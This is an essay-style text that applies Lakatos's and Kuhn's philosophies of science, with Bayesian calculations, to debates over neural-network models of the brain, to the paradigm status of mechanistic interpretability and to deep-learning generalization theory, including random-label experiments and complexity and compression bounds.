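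The same rule limits how often scientists can reasonably spare the core. Suppose predictions keep failing, and each time the scientists can blame a new auxiliary hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.6. The probability of $T$ drops from 0.9 to 0.78, then to 0.59, 0.37 and 0.19. The core is still probable after the first failure, but by the third it is more likely false than true.

A confirmed new prediction can reverse the decline. Suppose $T$ has a probability of 0.59 after two failures, and a revised theory predicts a result that has a probability of 0.6 if $T$ is true but only 0.1 if it is false. If observations confirm the prediction, the odds on $T$ rise sixfold and its probability returns to 0.90. A revision that only reproduces the result it was built to fit does not raise the probability of $T$, because it would have succeeded whether $T$ was true or false. This is a good reason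 for Lakatos's emphasis on new facts.

How far $T$'s probability falls also depends on its rivals. Suppose the initial probabilities are still 0.9 for $T$ and 0.6 for $A$, but the alternatives to $T$ give $E$ a probability of 0.9, while $T$ without $A$ gives it only 0.1. The probability of $T$ then falls to 0.29, and that of $A$ only to 0.43. Something like this happened to Newton's theory once Einstein had a rival theory that directly implied Mercury's observed motion.

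The calculation's obvious weakness is that nobody knows the right starting values for a theory of the brain, but it still helps explain the dispute over adversarial images. Doerig and colleagues wrote that these images refute networks as models of vision only on a Popperian view of science. However, someone could reach the same verdict by Bayes' rule if they were confident of the auxiliary hypotheses about the tested network, its training data and people's viewing time. The two sides may disagree less about philosophy than about how far to trust these assumptions, which experiments can test.

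### Neuroconnectionism

In the final version of their paper, published in 2023, Doerig and colleagues describe brain modelling with artificial networks as a Lakatosian research programme, which they call neuroconnectionism. They begin by saying that a good model should specify the brain's computations and account for both behaviour and neural activity. It should also work in natural settings, start from raw sensory input and show how its abilities arise through learning and development.

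The hard core consists of two assumptions. One is that meeting these demands requires complex models in which many parts share the work and repeat their calculations. The other is that artificial networks are a highly suitable language for such models, because they are simple enough to train and run but close enough to biology to compare with it. Doerig and colleagues call this balance the Goldilocks zone. Simulations of brain tissue in molecular detail fall outside it, because nobody can run them at the scale that complex behaviour requires. Psychologists' box-and-arrow diagrams also fall outside it, because they take no sensory input and have no parts to match with neurons.

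The belt contains the hypotheses that modellers test, each a choice of architecture, training data, objective or learning rule. To see whether recurrent connections matter, for example, researchers trained feedforward and recurrent networks with the same data, objective and learning rule. The recurrent networks better matched both the time course of human brain activity and people's reaction times. Such comparisons are necessary because even random networks can explain some of the variation in neural recordings.

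Doerig and colleagues base their claim that the programme is "highly progressive" mainly on the history of vision models. That history starts with the neocognitron, a network from around 1980 that Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on cells in the visual cortex. A more powerful successor, HMAX, matched people's rapid judgements of whether a picture shows something animate, but its activity poorly matched recordings from inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. In the mid-2010s, convolutional networks trained on large collections of photographs matched activity along the whole chain of areas leading to that area.

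One new complaint was that feedforward networks could not reproduce the time course of brain activity, so modellers added recurrence. Another was that networks needed millions of labelled pictures, which no child gets. Modellers then found ways to train networks without labels, and these matched the brain at least as well as networks trained with labels. Models of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, were revised in a similar way. The complaints about adversarial images and errors humans don't make remained unanswered.

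Some of these revisions are better evidence of progress than others. Anatomists had long known that the visual system has recurrent connections, and modellers added recurrence to repair the models' known failure to match the time course. Recurrence therefore mostly fixed a known problem, though the match with reaction times was a further success. Training without labels is stronger evidence because, with video as the input, it also accounted for the different functions of the brain's two main visual pathways, which had nothing to do with the complaint about labels.

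The best example of a new fact comes from a part of inferior temporal cortex that researchers had called a "no-man's land" because they did not know what its cells responded to. A team used a network trained to categorise pictures to map a space of objects, and from this map they successfully predicted the cells' preferences. This is close to what Le Verrier did with Neptune. A network model of attention also yielded the new prediction that attention adjusts early visual areas to optimise activity in later ones, rather than strictly following the tuning of the early cells. Doerig and colleagues mention no test of this prediction, so on their account the progress is only theoretical.

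In the dispute over texture, even a failed comparison between networks and brains may have led to a discovery. After experiments suggested that networks rely on texture, researchers examined the brain and found signs that inferior temporal cortex might encode texture too, contrary to the classic view that it represents objects.

So the programme has made some empirical progress in Lakatos's sense. But Doerig and colleagues also use a much weaker argument. They call adversarial images, reliance on texture and the lack of human-like symbolic reasoning "signposts" rather than "roadblocks" because these failures have opened new avenues of research. But almost any failure in a busy field opens new research. Astronomers, for example, spent decades searching for the hypothetical planet Vulcan. By Lakatos's standard, the new research must also make predictions that observations then confirm, and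 for adversarial images Doerig and colleagues report only partial repairs. They call training on adversarial images a questionable strategy for a model of human cognition. Adding features of the early visual cortex has had some success, but they say its effects need more study.

Doerig and colleagues are more open about another failure. In 2014, the networks that did best on engineering benchmarks also best predicted brain activity. Researchers could compare the latest engineering winner with brain data without having any hypothesis about the brain, which Doerig and colleagues call "computational opportunism". They say this no longer works, because newer architectures do better at their tasks but have "worse alignment with neural data". Bowers and colleagues note that other commentators saw the same trend on Brain-Score, although Wichmann and colleagues pointed to a network trained on four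 billion images that did much better on behavioural benchmarks.

An attractive hypothesis in the protective belt, that networks better at recognition are better models of the brain, had therefore failed. Doerig and colleagues respond that fitting an engineering model to brain data without a biological hypothesis is generally not part of neuroconnectionism. This response protects the core but predicts nothing. It is also a little convenient, because they count early matches between the brain and networks borrowed from engineering as successes of the programme, and so should count the failures of such networks too.

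Their more useful response is that modellers should add biological details and test which ones matter. Adding a biological feature will be progress if the network then predicts new data better than an equally capable network without it. This comparison has an identifiability problem, because very different networks can predict the same recordings equally well.

### A language that can express any mechanism

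Ten of the eleven people who wrote the neuroconnectionism paper also signed the reply by Golan and colleagues to Bowers and colleagues. In that reply, Golan and colleagues call networks a language for hypotheses and also argue that nobody could ever refute the whole class, because networks are universal approximators. With enough units, a recurrent network can imitate practically any dynamical system (anything whose state changes over time according to a rule) as closely as one likes, so some network could implement whatever mechanism the brain uses.

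Golan and colleagues argue that the many studies of failures that Bowers and colleagues cite show a field stating refutable hypotheses, refuting them and moving on, as a progressive programme should. They quote Lakatos's remark that theories "are born refuted and die refuted" and conclude that modellers should compare many models and report the relative successes of each. They also think that individual networks are unusually easy to refute, because a network that takes images as input makes a prediction for any picture an experimenter can think of, while a theory in words may make none.

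Bowers and colleagues reply that this is a defence against an "imaginary critique", because they object to overstated claims about particular networks, not to networks in general. Golan and colleagues offer two shortcomings as examples of progress, the reliance on texture and the weakness to adversarial images. Bowers and colleagues say that controlled experiments uncovered both, and that the second still has no solution. They add that Golan and colleagues name no insight that came from simply comparing models using large sets of natural images.

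Both sides are partly right, but their dispute over the language can be taken further. Let $C$ be the claim that some artificial network computes as the brain does. If networks can imitate every possible mechanism, $C$ is true whatever the brain turns out to do, so its probability is 1 before any experiment and neither failure nor success can change it. A high Brain-Score is then evidence about the network that received it, but not evidence for $C$.

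"A line or a parabola" was harder to refute than "a line", and $C$ is the extreme case. A feedforward network with given weights rules out a great deal, even though the language of networks rules out nothing.

The hard core that Doerig and colleagues state has more content than $C$. The approximation theorems show only that a suitable network exists, not how many units it needs, whether any training would find its weights or whether its parts would resemble those of a brain. The claim that networks are a *highly suitable* language is stronger. It could turn out false if another kind of model met the same demands with less trouble, or if trained networks kept failing to acquire abilities that people acquire easily.

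But then, if networks repeatedly fail to learn how an object's parts fit together, as they did in the experiments that Bowers and colleagues cite, the failures are some evidence against their suitability, even though a network with the right weights must exist. Defenders can't use the theorems to protect the claim from this evidence and still present it as a substantial claim about the brain. The debate about symbols shows the temptation to do this. Critics say that networks can't combine symbols by rules as people do. Doerig and colleagues reply that networks can in principle implement any such system, but rightly concede that the difference between current networks and people still needs an explanation.

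The most important difference from Newton's programme, it seems to me, is that Newton's core helped scientists find the repair. Le Verrier used the law of gravity and the errors in Uranus's predicted path to calculate where the missing planet had to be. A modeller can't work out from the core of neuroconnectionism whether a network is vulnerable to adversarial images because of its architecture, data, objective or learning rule, and so has to try changing them. When a repair works, most of the credit belongs to the specific hypothesis behind it, such as the idea that recurrence matters, and little to the core.

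A core this wide also makes it hard to tell whether the programme is doing better than its rivals. Doerig and colleagues begin their history with the neocognitron, while Bowers and colleagues list it among the older models that taught us something about vision but couldn't recognise photographs. Both groups also cite capsule networks, which group features into wholes. Doerig and colleagues credit them with solving the problems that standard networks had with uncrowding. Bowers and colleagues present them as the alternative that Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, pursued because he had rejected current networks as models of human vision. If the programme includes every successful model made of simple connected units, few rivals are left that could beat it.

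Bowers and colleagues also object that networks rarely make surprising predictions that controlled experiments then confirm, and mostly account for results that psychologists already had. Lakatos would have taken this criticism seriously. The map of inferior temporal cortex is an exception, but it concerns brain recordings. A similar success in predicting human behaviour would help the programme more than many further repairs.

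### How long to wait

Lakatos asked for empirical progress only "intermittently", and he never said how long the gaps could be. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend pointed out that if a stalled programme may still recover, its members can always ask, "why not wait a bit longer?", and so the standard never requires them to stop.

String theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings, is a good test of the objection. When Johansson and Matsubara examined it in 2009, it had produced no new testable prediction after decades of work. String theorists had hoped to derive the constants of nature, such as the strengths of the forces, but got a vast number of possible values instead. Some of them then proposed a vast number of universes, each with its own constants. The hard core gave no reason to propose them, and the idea came only after the derivation had failed. Johansson and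 Matsubara conclude that the programme was degenerating by Lakatos's criterion. They don't tell string theorists to quit, because Lakatos's rule was to *replace* a degenerating programme with a progressive one, and they found no progressive rival.

They also report a defence of Lakatos by the philosopher Ian Hacking, who read the method as a guide for historians. Historians can say when the search for Vulcan stopped being worthwhile because they know how it ended. This answers Feyerabend by giving up part of what Lakatos wanted. According to Branahl, Lakatos also hoped in his earlier work to identify trouble in current programmes. A scientist deciding what to work on next year has to judge a programme before its outcome is known.

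Branahl proposes a third category, the stagnant programme, for cases in which there is too little evidence to call a programme either progressive or degenerating. It has to meet four conditions:

- Its own members agree that it has gone too long without empirical progress to count as progressive.
- It has no competitor that is making such progress.
- The obstacle lies outside the theory, for example in the cost of an experiment or the limits of instruments, rather than in false predictions or a badly posed problem.
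- The problem is important enough that many researchers still want to work on it.

Branahl has fundamental physics in mind, where the wait for a decisive experiment can outlast a career. He doesn't set a time limit, and admits that for any number one might choose, "Feyerabend wins". He expects researchers in each discipline to have their own sense of how long is too long, which leaves much of the decision to people whose careers depend on it. The last condition has a similar problem, because it counts funding and a new generation of researchers as signs of importance, and a fashionable programme can attract both without deserving them.

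Still, the distinction is sound, and the Bayesian calculation helps to show why. The odds on a hard core fall when its predictions fail repeatedly and each failure needs a new excuse. Time alone does not change them, so they stay where they were if nobody can run the test. This partly answers Feyerabend, since one should count the excuses rather than the years. But members can still disagree about how plausible each excuse was, and so about how much each failure lowered the odds.

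Defenders of neuroconnectionism could not call it stagnant in Branahl's sense, because it has more data than it can explain and new networks are easy to test. Branahl says that when unexplained data pile up, the fault lies with the theory, and scientists must adjust or discard it. The programme can therefore be judged now, at least provisionally. So can predictive coding, whose defenders have also revised it repeatedly.

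Doerig and colleagues could make that judgement easier by naming a result that would lead them to call the programme degenerating. Instead, they end with ten things that the programme still lacks, including symbolic reasoning, learning in social contexts and learning efficiently from little data. They take the fact that networks could in principle have all of these as a sign of the programme's potential, and write that "time will tell". One reasonable choice would be a finding that each new repair fixes only the test for which modellers designed it. For instance, biologically inspired layers might make networks more robust to adversarial images but no more like people in any other respect. If the same happened with richer data and with networks that control a body, the case for progress would look poor.

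Even then, under Lakatos's rule, researchers would need a better programme to switch to. Grossberg's models explain grouping effects that standard deep networks miss, but they work on simple patterns rather than photographs. Golan and colleagues consider the ability to process any image essential, while Bowers and colleagues call it "a perk, not a barrier to entry". Until the two sides agree on which tests matter most, each can claim its own programme is ahead.

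## The case for normal science within a shared paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their careers on work that doesn't test basic theories. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called this work normal science and argued that mature sciences depend on it. Popper wanted scientists to keep trying to refute their most important theories, while Lakatos let them protect a hard core as long as their revisions kept predicting new facts. Kuhn thought a community makes more progress if its members mostly stop arguing about the core and work on the details.

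### From scattered facts to shared puzzles

In Kuhn's account, researchers in a new field start by collecting facts more or less at random, although the study guide *Thomas Kuhn's Structure of Scientific Revolutions* notes that they often already hold beliefs that influence what they collect. Rival schools have their own methods and theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that this slows progress because the schools put so much effort into arguing over fundamentals. The field matures when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that researchers from the other schools join it.

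That solution becomes a paradigm in the narrow sense, a model for later researchers to imitate. Newton's *Principia* gave physicists laws of motion and gravity, examples of how to apply them, and the new mathematics this required. Researchers learn from such a model which puzzles to try next, how to approach them and what a good answer looks like. In the broader sense, a paradigm also includes the community's instruments, values and assumptions about what the world contains.

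A scientist doing normal science is much like someone doing a crossword. Both assume there is an answer, know roughly which methods will find it, and expect success to depend mainly on their own ability.

### Why a failure counts against the researcher

Kuhn held that in normal science, failure to solve a problem "discredits only the scientist and not the theory." Similarly, people who get stuck on a crossword rarely conclude that it has no solution.

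Kuhn argued that a puzzle exists only for people who assume the paradigm is sound. Someone would look for the mistake in a Newtonian calculation of the Moon's path only if they expected Newton's laws to give the right path. He also thought that no paradigm that still guides research fits all the facts, so a researcher who questioned the foundations at every misfit would get little done.

Astronomers were patient with Newton's theory when it mispredicted the Moon's motion. The point in the Moon's orbit closest to the Earth slowly moves around the Earth, and for sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion was only half of what astronomers observed. Some people proposed changing the inverse-square law, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law didn't need changing and that mathematicians had applied it wrongly. Newtonian predictions of the speed of sound were also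 wrong for a long time, until experiments on heat, which physicists had done for other reasons, explained the discrepancy. Astronomers were equally patient with a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but in that case Newton's theory was wrong.

Normal scientists still test their proposed solutions to puzzles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn accepted that these solutions can fail in the way Popper described. Golan and colleagues likewise hold that individual networks such as ResNet-50 can fail this way.

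Kuhn didn't use probabilities, but we can use the Bayesian rule that explained Lakatos's negative heuristic to see when it is reasonable to blame the researcher rather than the paradigm for a failed prediction. Suppose a paradigm has solved so many puzzles that its users give it a probability of 0.99, and they give 0.6 to the assumption that a certain calculation is correct. If the prediction fails, the odds on the paradigm fall from 99:1 to 39.6:1, so its probability is still about 0.98. In a young field whose basic assumptions start at 0.5, the same failure lowers their probability to about 0.29. Blaming the researcher, as the carpenter proverb advises, is therefore reasonable only when the paradigm has already been successful.

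### Anomaly, crisis and replacement

Some puzzles go unsolved for so long, or matter so much, that researchers begin to treat them as a problem with the paradigm itself. Kuhn found no general rule for which puzzles these will be. Errors in Ptolemy's astronomy became pressing partly because people needed accurate calendars, and partly because astronomers had tried for so long to remove them.

Kuhn also denied that there is a sharp line between puzzles and counterexamples. Copernicus saw counterexamples where most of Ptolemy's other successors saw puzzles. The two sides in the dispute over adversarial images differ in much the same way.

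In a crisis, researchers try many modifications of the paradigm. Each works in part, but none wins general acceptance. Researchers still have a paradigm but no longer agree on what it is. Shortly before the new quantum mechanics arrived, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics. Less than five months later, Werner Heisenberg's work had given him hope again.

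Kuhn thought that crises end in one of three ways: ordinary methods solve the problem after all, researchers leave it to a later generation with better tools, or a new paradigm replaces the old one. He insisted that scientists never drop a paradigm without adopting another, because they could not do research without one. According to the introduction to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, only competition between groups of scientists has ever led scientists to reject an accepted theory.

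### Whether interpretability has a paradigm

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs, using the networks' weights and internal activity. People often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", but its members disagree about whether the label is appropriate.

Daniel Tan, who works in the field, argued in 2024 that it lacks good paradigms. He thought a good paradigm has strong evidence, covers many seemingly different cases and gives researchers something to build on. His favourite candidate was a mathematical description that splits the computation of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, into many nearly linear pieces. He found it rigorous but too low-level. Similarly, a complete account of an organism's chemistry wouldn't show whether the organism has goals.

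Tan was less impressed by the claim that networks store features as directions, because it predicts so little. If researchers look for a direction that represents some property and can't find one, the data may be poor, the network may be a bad choice, or the claim may be false, which is the Duhem–Quine problem again. He was fairly confident of a third candidate, superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. But he thought the evidence had not yet ruled out other explanations.

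Tan's conclusion depends heavily on the word "good", because Tan asks for more than Kuhn did. A Kuhnian paradigm doesn't have to be rigorous, or even true, so long as a community shares it and can use it to find and solve puzzles. By that definition, superposition may already have qualified, since it had led many researchers to work on the same problem.

Lee Sharkey, another interpretability researcher, argued the opposite in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, published in June 2025. He argues that the field has always had a paradigm, because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of explaining thought with networks of simple units. It took from them the ideas that networks represent things, that one representation can be spread across many units, and that representations can add together and form hierarchies.

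The methods also have precedents in neuroscience. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with single brain cells in 1959. They also switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning brain tissue. The standards for a worthwhile result carried over too. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported a unit in a network that responded to Donald Trump.

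### Sharkey's two waves

Within this large paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes smaller ones, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many machine-learning researchers doubted that anyone would find understandable structure inside deep networks, so finding any was a contribution. Researchers mainly visualised what the hidden units responded to. Towards the end, they described features as the fundamental units of networks and said that weights connect features into circuits.

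Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were the anomaly that ended the first wave. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, labelling neurons one at a time can't explain the network. Neuroscientists had known about such cells for years, perhaps since 1998, and called the property mixed selectivity. Sharkey therefore thinks the crisis arose because interpretability researchers had failed to adopt an idea from neuroscience, their parent field.

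The second wave began in 2022, when Elhage and co-workers published a detailed study of superposition in toy models. Researchers turned from individual units to directions in activity. They found these directions with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Neuroscientists had been using the underlying method, sparse coding, since the 1990s. Much of the work that followed looked like normal science. For instance, early sparse autoencoders underestimated how strong features were, and several teams quickly proposed corrections.

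Other anomalies remained. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, larger dictionaries split features into smaller ones, and nobody had a consistent account of representations that span several layers. Practical tests of the method gave mixed results. Sharkey thinks a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues pushed the field into crisis, although he acknowledges that some researchers remain committed to the second wave and are still making progress.

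Sharkey's own team is developing a possible successor called parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights rather than its activity, as the second wave does. The components must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce what the network does. Sharkey defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one of these components. In June 2025, he said the methods were not scalable or robust enough to show in practice that they resolve the anomalies, and he did not claim that they amounted to a third wave.

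The second half of this history fits Kuhn's account quite well, especially the partial solutions that Sharkey calls incoherent with each other. The first crisis fits less well, because researchers ended it by borrowing more from the paradigm they already had, which is closer to a late success of normal science than to a revolution. In Sharkey's defence, Kuhn did allow for small revolutions that affect only a few specialists. Sharkey's claim of a second crisis also deserves some caution, because his evidence is largely his sense of the mood in the field and he is proposing a replacement paradigm.

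The claim that the field inherited its standards also has a problem. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. Both explanations looked valid, and researchers had no agreed criteria for choosing between them. A Kuhnian paradigm should provide a standard for judging solutions, which interpretability researchers seem to lack here, although they share many puzzles and methods.

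### What turns on the label

Sharkey concedes that his conclusion depends on which field interpretability is compared with. He thinks it could reasonably be called pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning, because its researchers have had to fight for recognition there and to establish an agreed set of facts and practices. A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted some of the parallels, arguing that scientists in nearly every field turn things up or down to see what happens, so switching off units hardly shows that interpretability descends from neuroscience.

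Adam Shai, another researcher who replied to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, agreed about the inheritance but drew a gloomier conclusion. Sharkey attributes the slow progress of computational neuroscience to how hard it is to do computational science on brains. Shai points out that experiments on artificial networks are easy, yet researchers have made little progress after several years of them. He calls this weak evidence that the framework itself is wrong. The comparison is also a good control, because it removes one explanation that neuroscientists could give for their failures, the difficulty of experimenting on brains.

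Shai also doubted that parameter decomposition was very different from the second wave. To make the point, he rewrote part of Sharkey's argument, replacing weights with activity, as if it announced a new paradigm called "activation decomposition". Sharkey answered that a method designed to fix the second wave's anomalies was bound to resemble it, but should at least clarify what words such as "feature" mean.

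Shai asked what an ordinary researcher should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm rather than no paradigm. Sharkey replied, "I'm not actually sure if this is very action-relevant". He thought familiarity with neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

The commenter TsviBT wanted to keep a special word for fields that have no satisfactory paradigm for the questions that matter most. Tan replied that one could just say interpretability "lacks good paradigms" instead of calling it pre-paradigmatic. TsviBT answered that a word would mark such fields as a group with common features, and that being in the group has implications for how people should do research and build up the field. TsviBT didn't say what those implications were, so it is hard to see what the word would add.

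Kuhn wrote that research in a crisis resembles research before a first paradigm, except that the disagreements are smaller and more clearly defined. A field with a poor paradigm therefore has a useful list of known failures, which a field without a paradigm lacks. Anyone who proposes a successor to sparse autoencoders can check it against the anomalies Sharkey describes, as he does with parameter decomposition. Without a paradigm, researchers would first have to agree on what a proposal should explain.

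Whether a field has a shared paradigm should also affect how much researchers standardise and how they respond to failed experiments. Shared benchmarks and software save effort when people agree on what they are measuring. If they don't agree, a benchmark may only build in the assumptions of whichever school built it first. When an experiment fails under a trusted paradigm, it is sensible to look first for a mistake in the experiment, but in a field without one, the basic assumptions are at least as likely to be wrong.

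Still, someone who accepts Sharkey's diagnosis and someone who accepts Tan's could reasonably do similar work next year. If the second wave is in crisis, researchers have lost much of the trust that would justify protecting its basic assumptions, so it makes sense to try several alternatives at once. The label "pre-paradigmatic" probably does most harm when researchers take it to mean that nobody has worked on their problem before. The late discovery of polysemantic neurons suggests that this mistake is harmful, and another commenter complained that interpretability researchers have similarly ignored older work on explaining machine-learning models.

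### Laws and exploration

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a field can have normal science without general laws, which fits Kuhn's view that a paradigm rests mainly on agreed examples of good work. They still want interpretability researchers to look for laws. They distinguish sciences that look for general principles, such as physics, from sciences that describe and classify, as biology often does. A researcher who catalogues every feature in a network may be doing much the same as a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

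In a rating of four kinds of interpretability method on several virtues, clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis all did poorly on the use of general laws. Researchers who analyse circuits, for example, usually have no principle that tells them which circuits to expect in a new network. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation of a network into a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy, did moderately well.

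Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that sciences that look for laws have tended to progress faster. This may be true, but it's weak evidence that looking for laws *causes* faster progress. Physicists may have found laws early because planets and pendulums are simpler than beetles, and it isn't obvious whether a trained network is more like a pendulum or a beetle.

A shortage of laws also affects the kind of experiments people can do. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a prediction, from exploratory research, which starts from a reproducible result and looks for something new. Nguyen thinks exploratory research dominates AI because theory rarely gives precise predictions. Researchers then propose many explanations after the fact, and several may fit the same behaviour.

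Exploration is a sensible way to begin, and Sharkey's first wave was largely exploratory. But a surprising result is an anomaly only if a theory had led people to expect something else. If someone exploring a network finds a unit that responds to both cats and cars, the finding is a problem only for a theory that says each unit stands for one thing. Any explanation researchers then propose needs a confirmatory test on new data.

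### When a paradigm deserves to go

Critics accused Kuhn of making science irrational, because he denied that any rule determines when scientists should switch paradigms. He named five qualities that scientists everywhere look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research. But two reasonable people can disagree about which theory is simpler, or about how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him by noting that a judgement can be reasonable without following a rule. For example, we recognise a family resemblance between two faces without being able to state a rule for it.

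The history of AI shows how much the choice between paradigms can depend on how people weigh performance against understanding. In Nguyen's account, engineers could trace the reasoning of the early symbolic programs step by step, and the later methods of classical statistical learning came with mathematical guarantees about their performance on new data. Deep learning then performed much better, although researchers understood far less about why it worked. Kuhn recognised that a new paradigm can lose explanations that the old one provided, which philosophers now call Kuhn-loss. Someone who wants programs that work will think deep learning deserved to win, but someone who wants to understand intelligence could accept the same facts and still be unsure.

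Kuhn says a replacement paradigm should solve most of the anomalies that caused the crisis and keep most of its predecessor's ability to solve problems. By this standard, interpretability researchers had no reason to switch to parameter decomposition in June 2025, though they had good reason to keep working on it. It resolved the anomalies only in theory, and nobody had shown that it could match sparse autoencoders on large networks.

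Kuhn's account is much weaker when a paradigm has no rival. If a failure discredits only the scientist, and scientists never drop a paradigm without a replacement, a bad paradigm could survive indefinitely because nobody has thought of a better one. Kuhn meant his claims partly as advice, calling some of them "sometimes normative", but here he mostly describes what scientists do. The fact that they have always waited for a replacement doesn't show they were right to trust the old paradigm in the meantime.

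Researchers can use a paradigm without believing it. Kuhn is right that failures alone rarely change how they work, because they can't switch to a replacement that doesn't exist. Repeated failures can still lower the probability that the paradigm is true, just as they did for Lakatos's hard core. An interpretability researcher might therefore keep using sparse autoencoders because they are the best tool available, while doubting that the directions they find are the network's real units.

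## How theories of deep learning fared when results went against them

People who study artificial networks can record every weight and rerun training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a brain. They therefore need fewer auxiliary hypotheses to connect a theory to an observation, and a contrary result should be harder to explain away. Since 2016, experiments have conflicted with accepted ideas about why networks do well on new data, what happens to information inside them during training, and how large a training step can safely be.

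### Capacity and random labels

A network generalizes well if its error on new examples (test error) is not much larger than its error on the examples it trained on (training error). The traditional explanation for good generalization is limited capacity. If a class of models can fit only a few of the possible ways to label the data, a model from that class that fits the real labels has probably found a real pattern.

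One measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin for each of the $n$ training examples, use the results as labels of $+1$ or $-1$, and see how well the best model in the class $\mathcal{H}$ can match them:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{h}\, \frac{c_1 h(x_1) + c_2 h(x_2) + \dots + c_n h(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

Here $c_1$ is the coin toss for the first example $x_1$, $h(x_1)$ is the model's answer to it, the maximum picks out the best-matching model in the class, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all possible tosses. A class that can match any sequence of tosses has a complexity of 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the resulting bound, which holds with high probability:

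$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + 2\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + C.$$

$R(h)$ is the expected error on new examples, $\hat{R}(h)$ is the training error, and $C$ is a term that shrinks as the data grow. If the complexity is 0.03 and $C$ is 0.01, a model with no training errors will get at most 7% of new examples wrong. If the complexity is 1, the bound is above 200%, which every model satisfies. The bound based on another common measure, the VC dimension (the largest number of examples that the class can fit under every possible labelling), becomes useless in the same way.

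If networks generalize because their capacity is limited, a network that does well on real photographs should struggle to fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 10 classes, and on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random ones, keeping every other setting the same. In the same line of experiments, networks also learned labels for random static. The table gives error rates in percent for training without explicit regularization (extra measures against overfitting).

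| Network and data | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.47 | 40.20 | 4.80 | 99.89 |

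The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. They did no better than guessing on test data, because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

This was a severe test, because a network with limited capacity would have failed to fit the random labels. The result also rules out any explanation based only on the architecture, the learning rule and the photographs. These were the same in both conditions, so a measure that depends only on them can't explain why Inception's test error was 14% with the true labels and 90% with random ones. This excludes Rademacher complexity and VC dimension. It also excludes uniform stability, which measures how much the learned model could change if someone replaced a single training example, because that depends on the learning rule but not on the labels.

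Zhang and colleagues tested a possible defence, that regularization shrinks the set of models a network can reach in practice, by switching the regularizers off. Small Inception's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but remained far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With two regularizers switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when training penalized large weights. Regularization may therefore limit the capacity of some networks, but networks can evidently generalize without it.

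None of this refutes the bound, which is a theorem. What failed was the claim that the bound explains why these networks generalize.

Zhang and colleagues also considered a replacement theory, that training itself might favour simple solutions. In simple linear models, the usual training method finds the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data perfectly. But their results on handwritten digits counted against this version of the idea. Preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, yet the size of the solution's weights rose from about 220 to 390. They concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple.

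Wilson argues that theorists had had one for decades. For an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

$P(h)$ is a weight the theorist assigns to each possible model before seeing the data. The formula depends on the trained network's weight, not on the capacity of the whole class, so the class may contain models that fit any noise. If the theorist gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions, $\log\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is roughly 0.69 times the size in bits of the smallest file that can store the network.

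A rough calculation shows how this separates true labels from random ones. If a network with no training errors on the true labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures compresses to 1,000 bytes (an invented figure), the bound on its test error is about 24% for $\delta = 0.05$. A network that fits random labels can't be compressed that far, because a list of 50,000 random choices among ten classes contains about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces the whole list can't have a much shorter description. Its bound is about 107%, which guarantees nothing.

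A thousand bytes is tiny for a network with over a million weights, but researchers have obtained useful bounds for real networks. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters, which holds with at least 95% probability.

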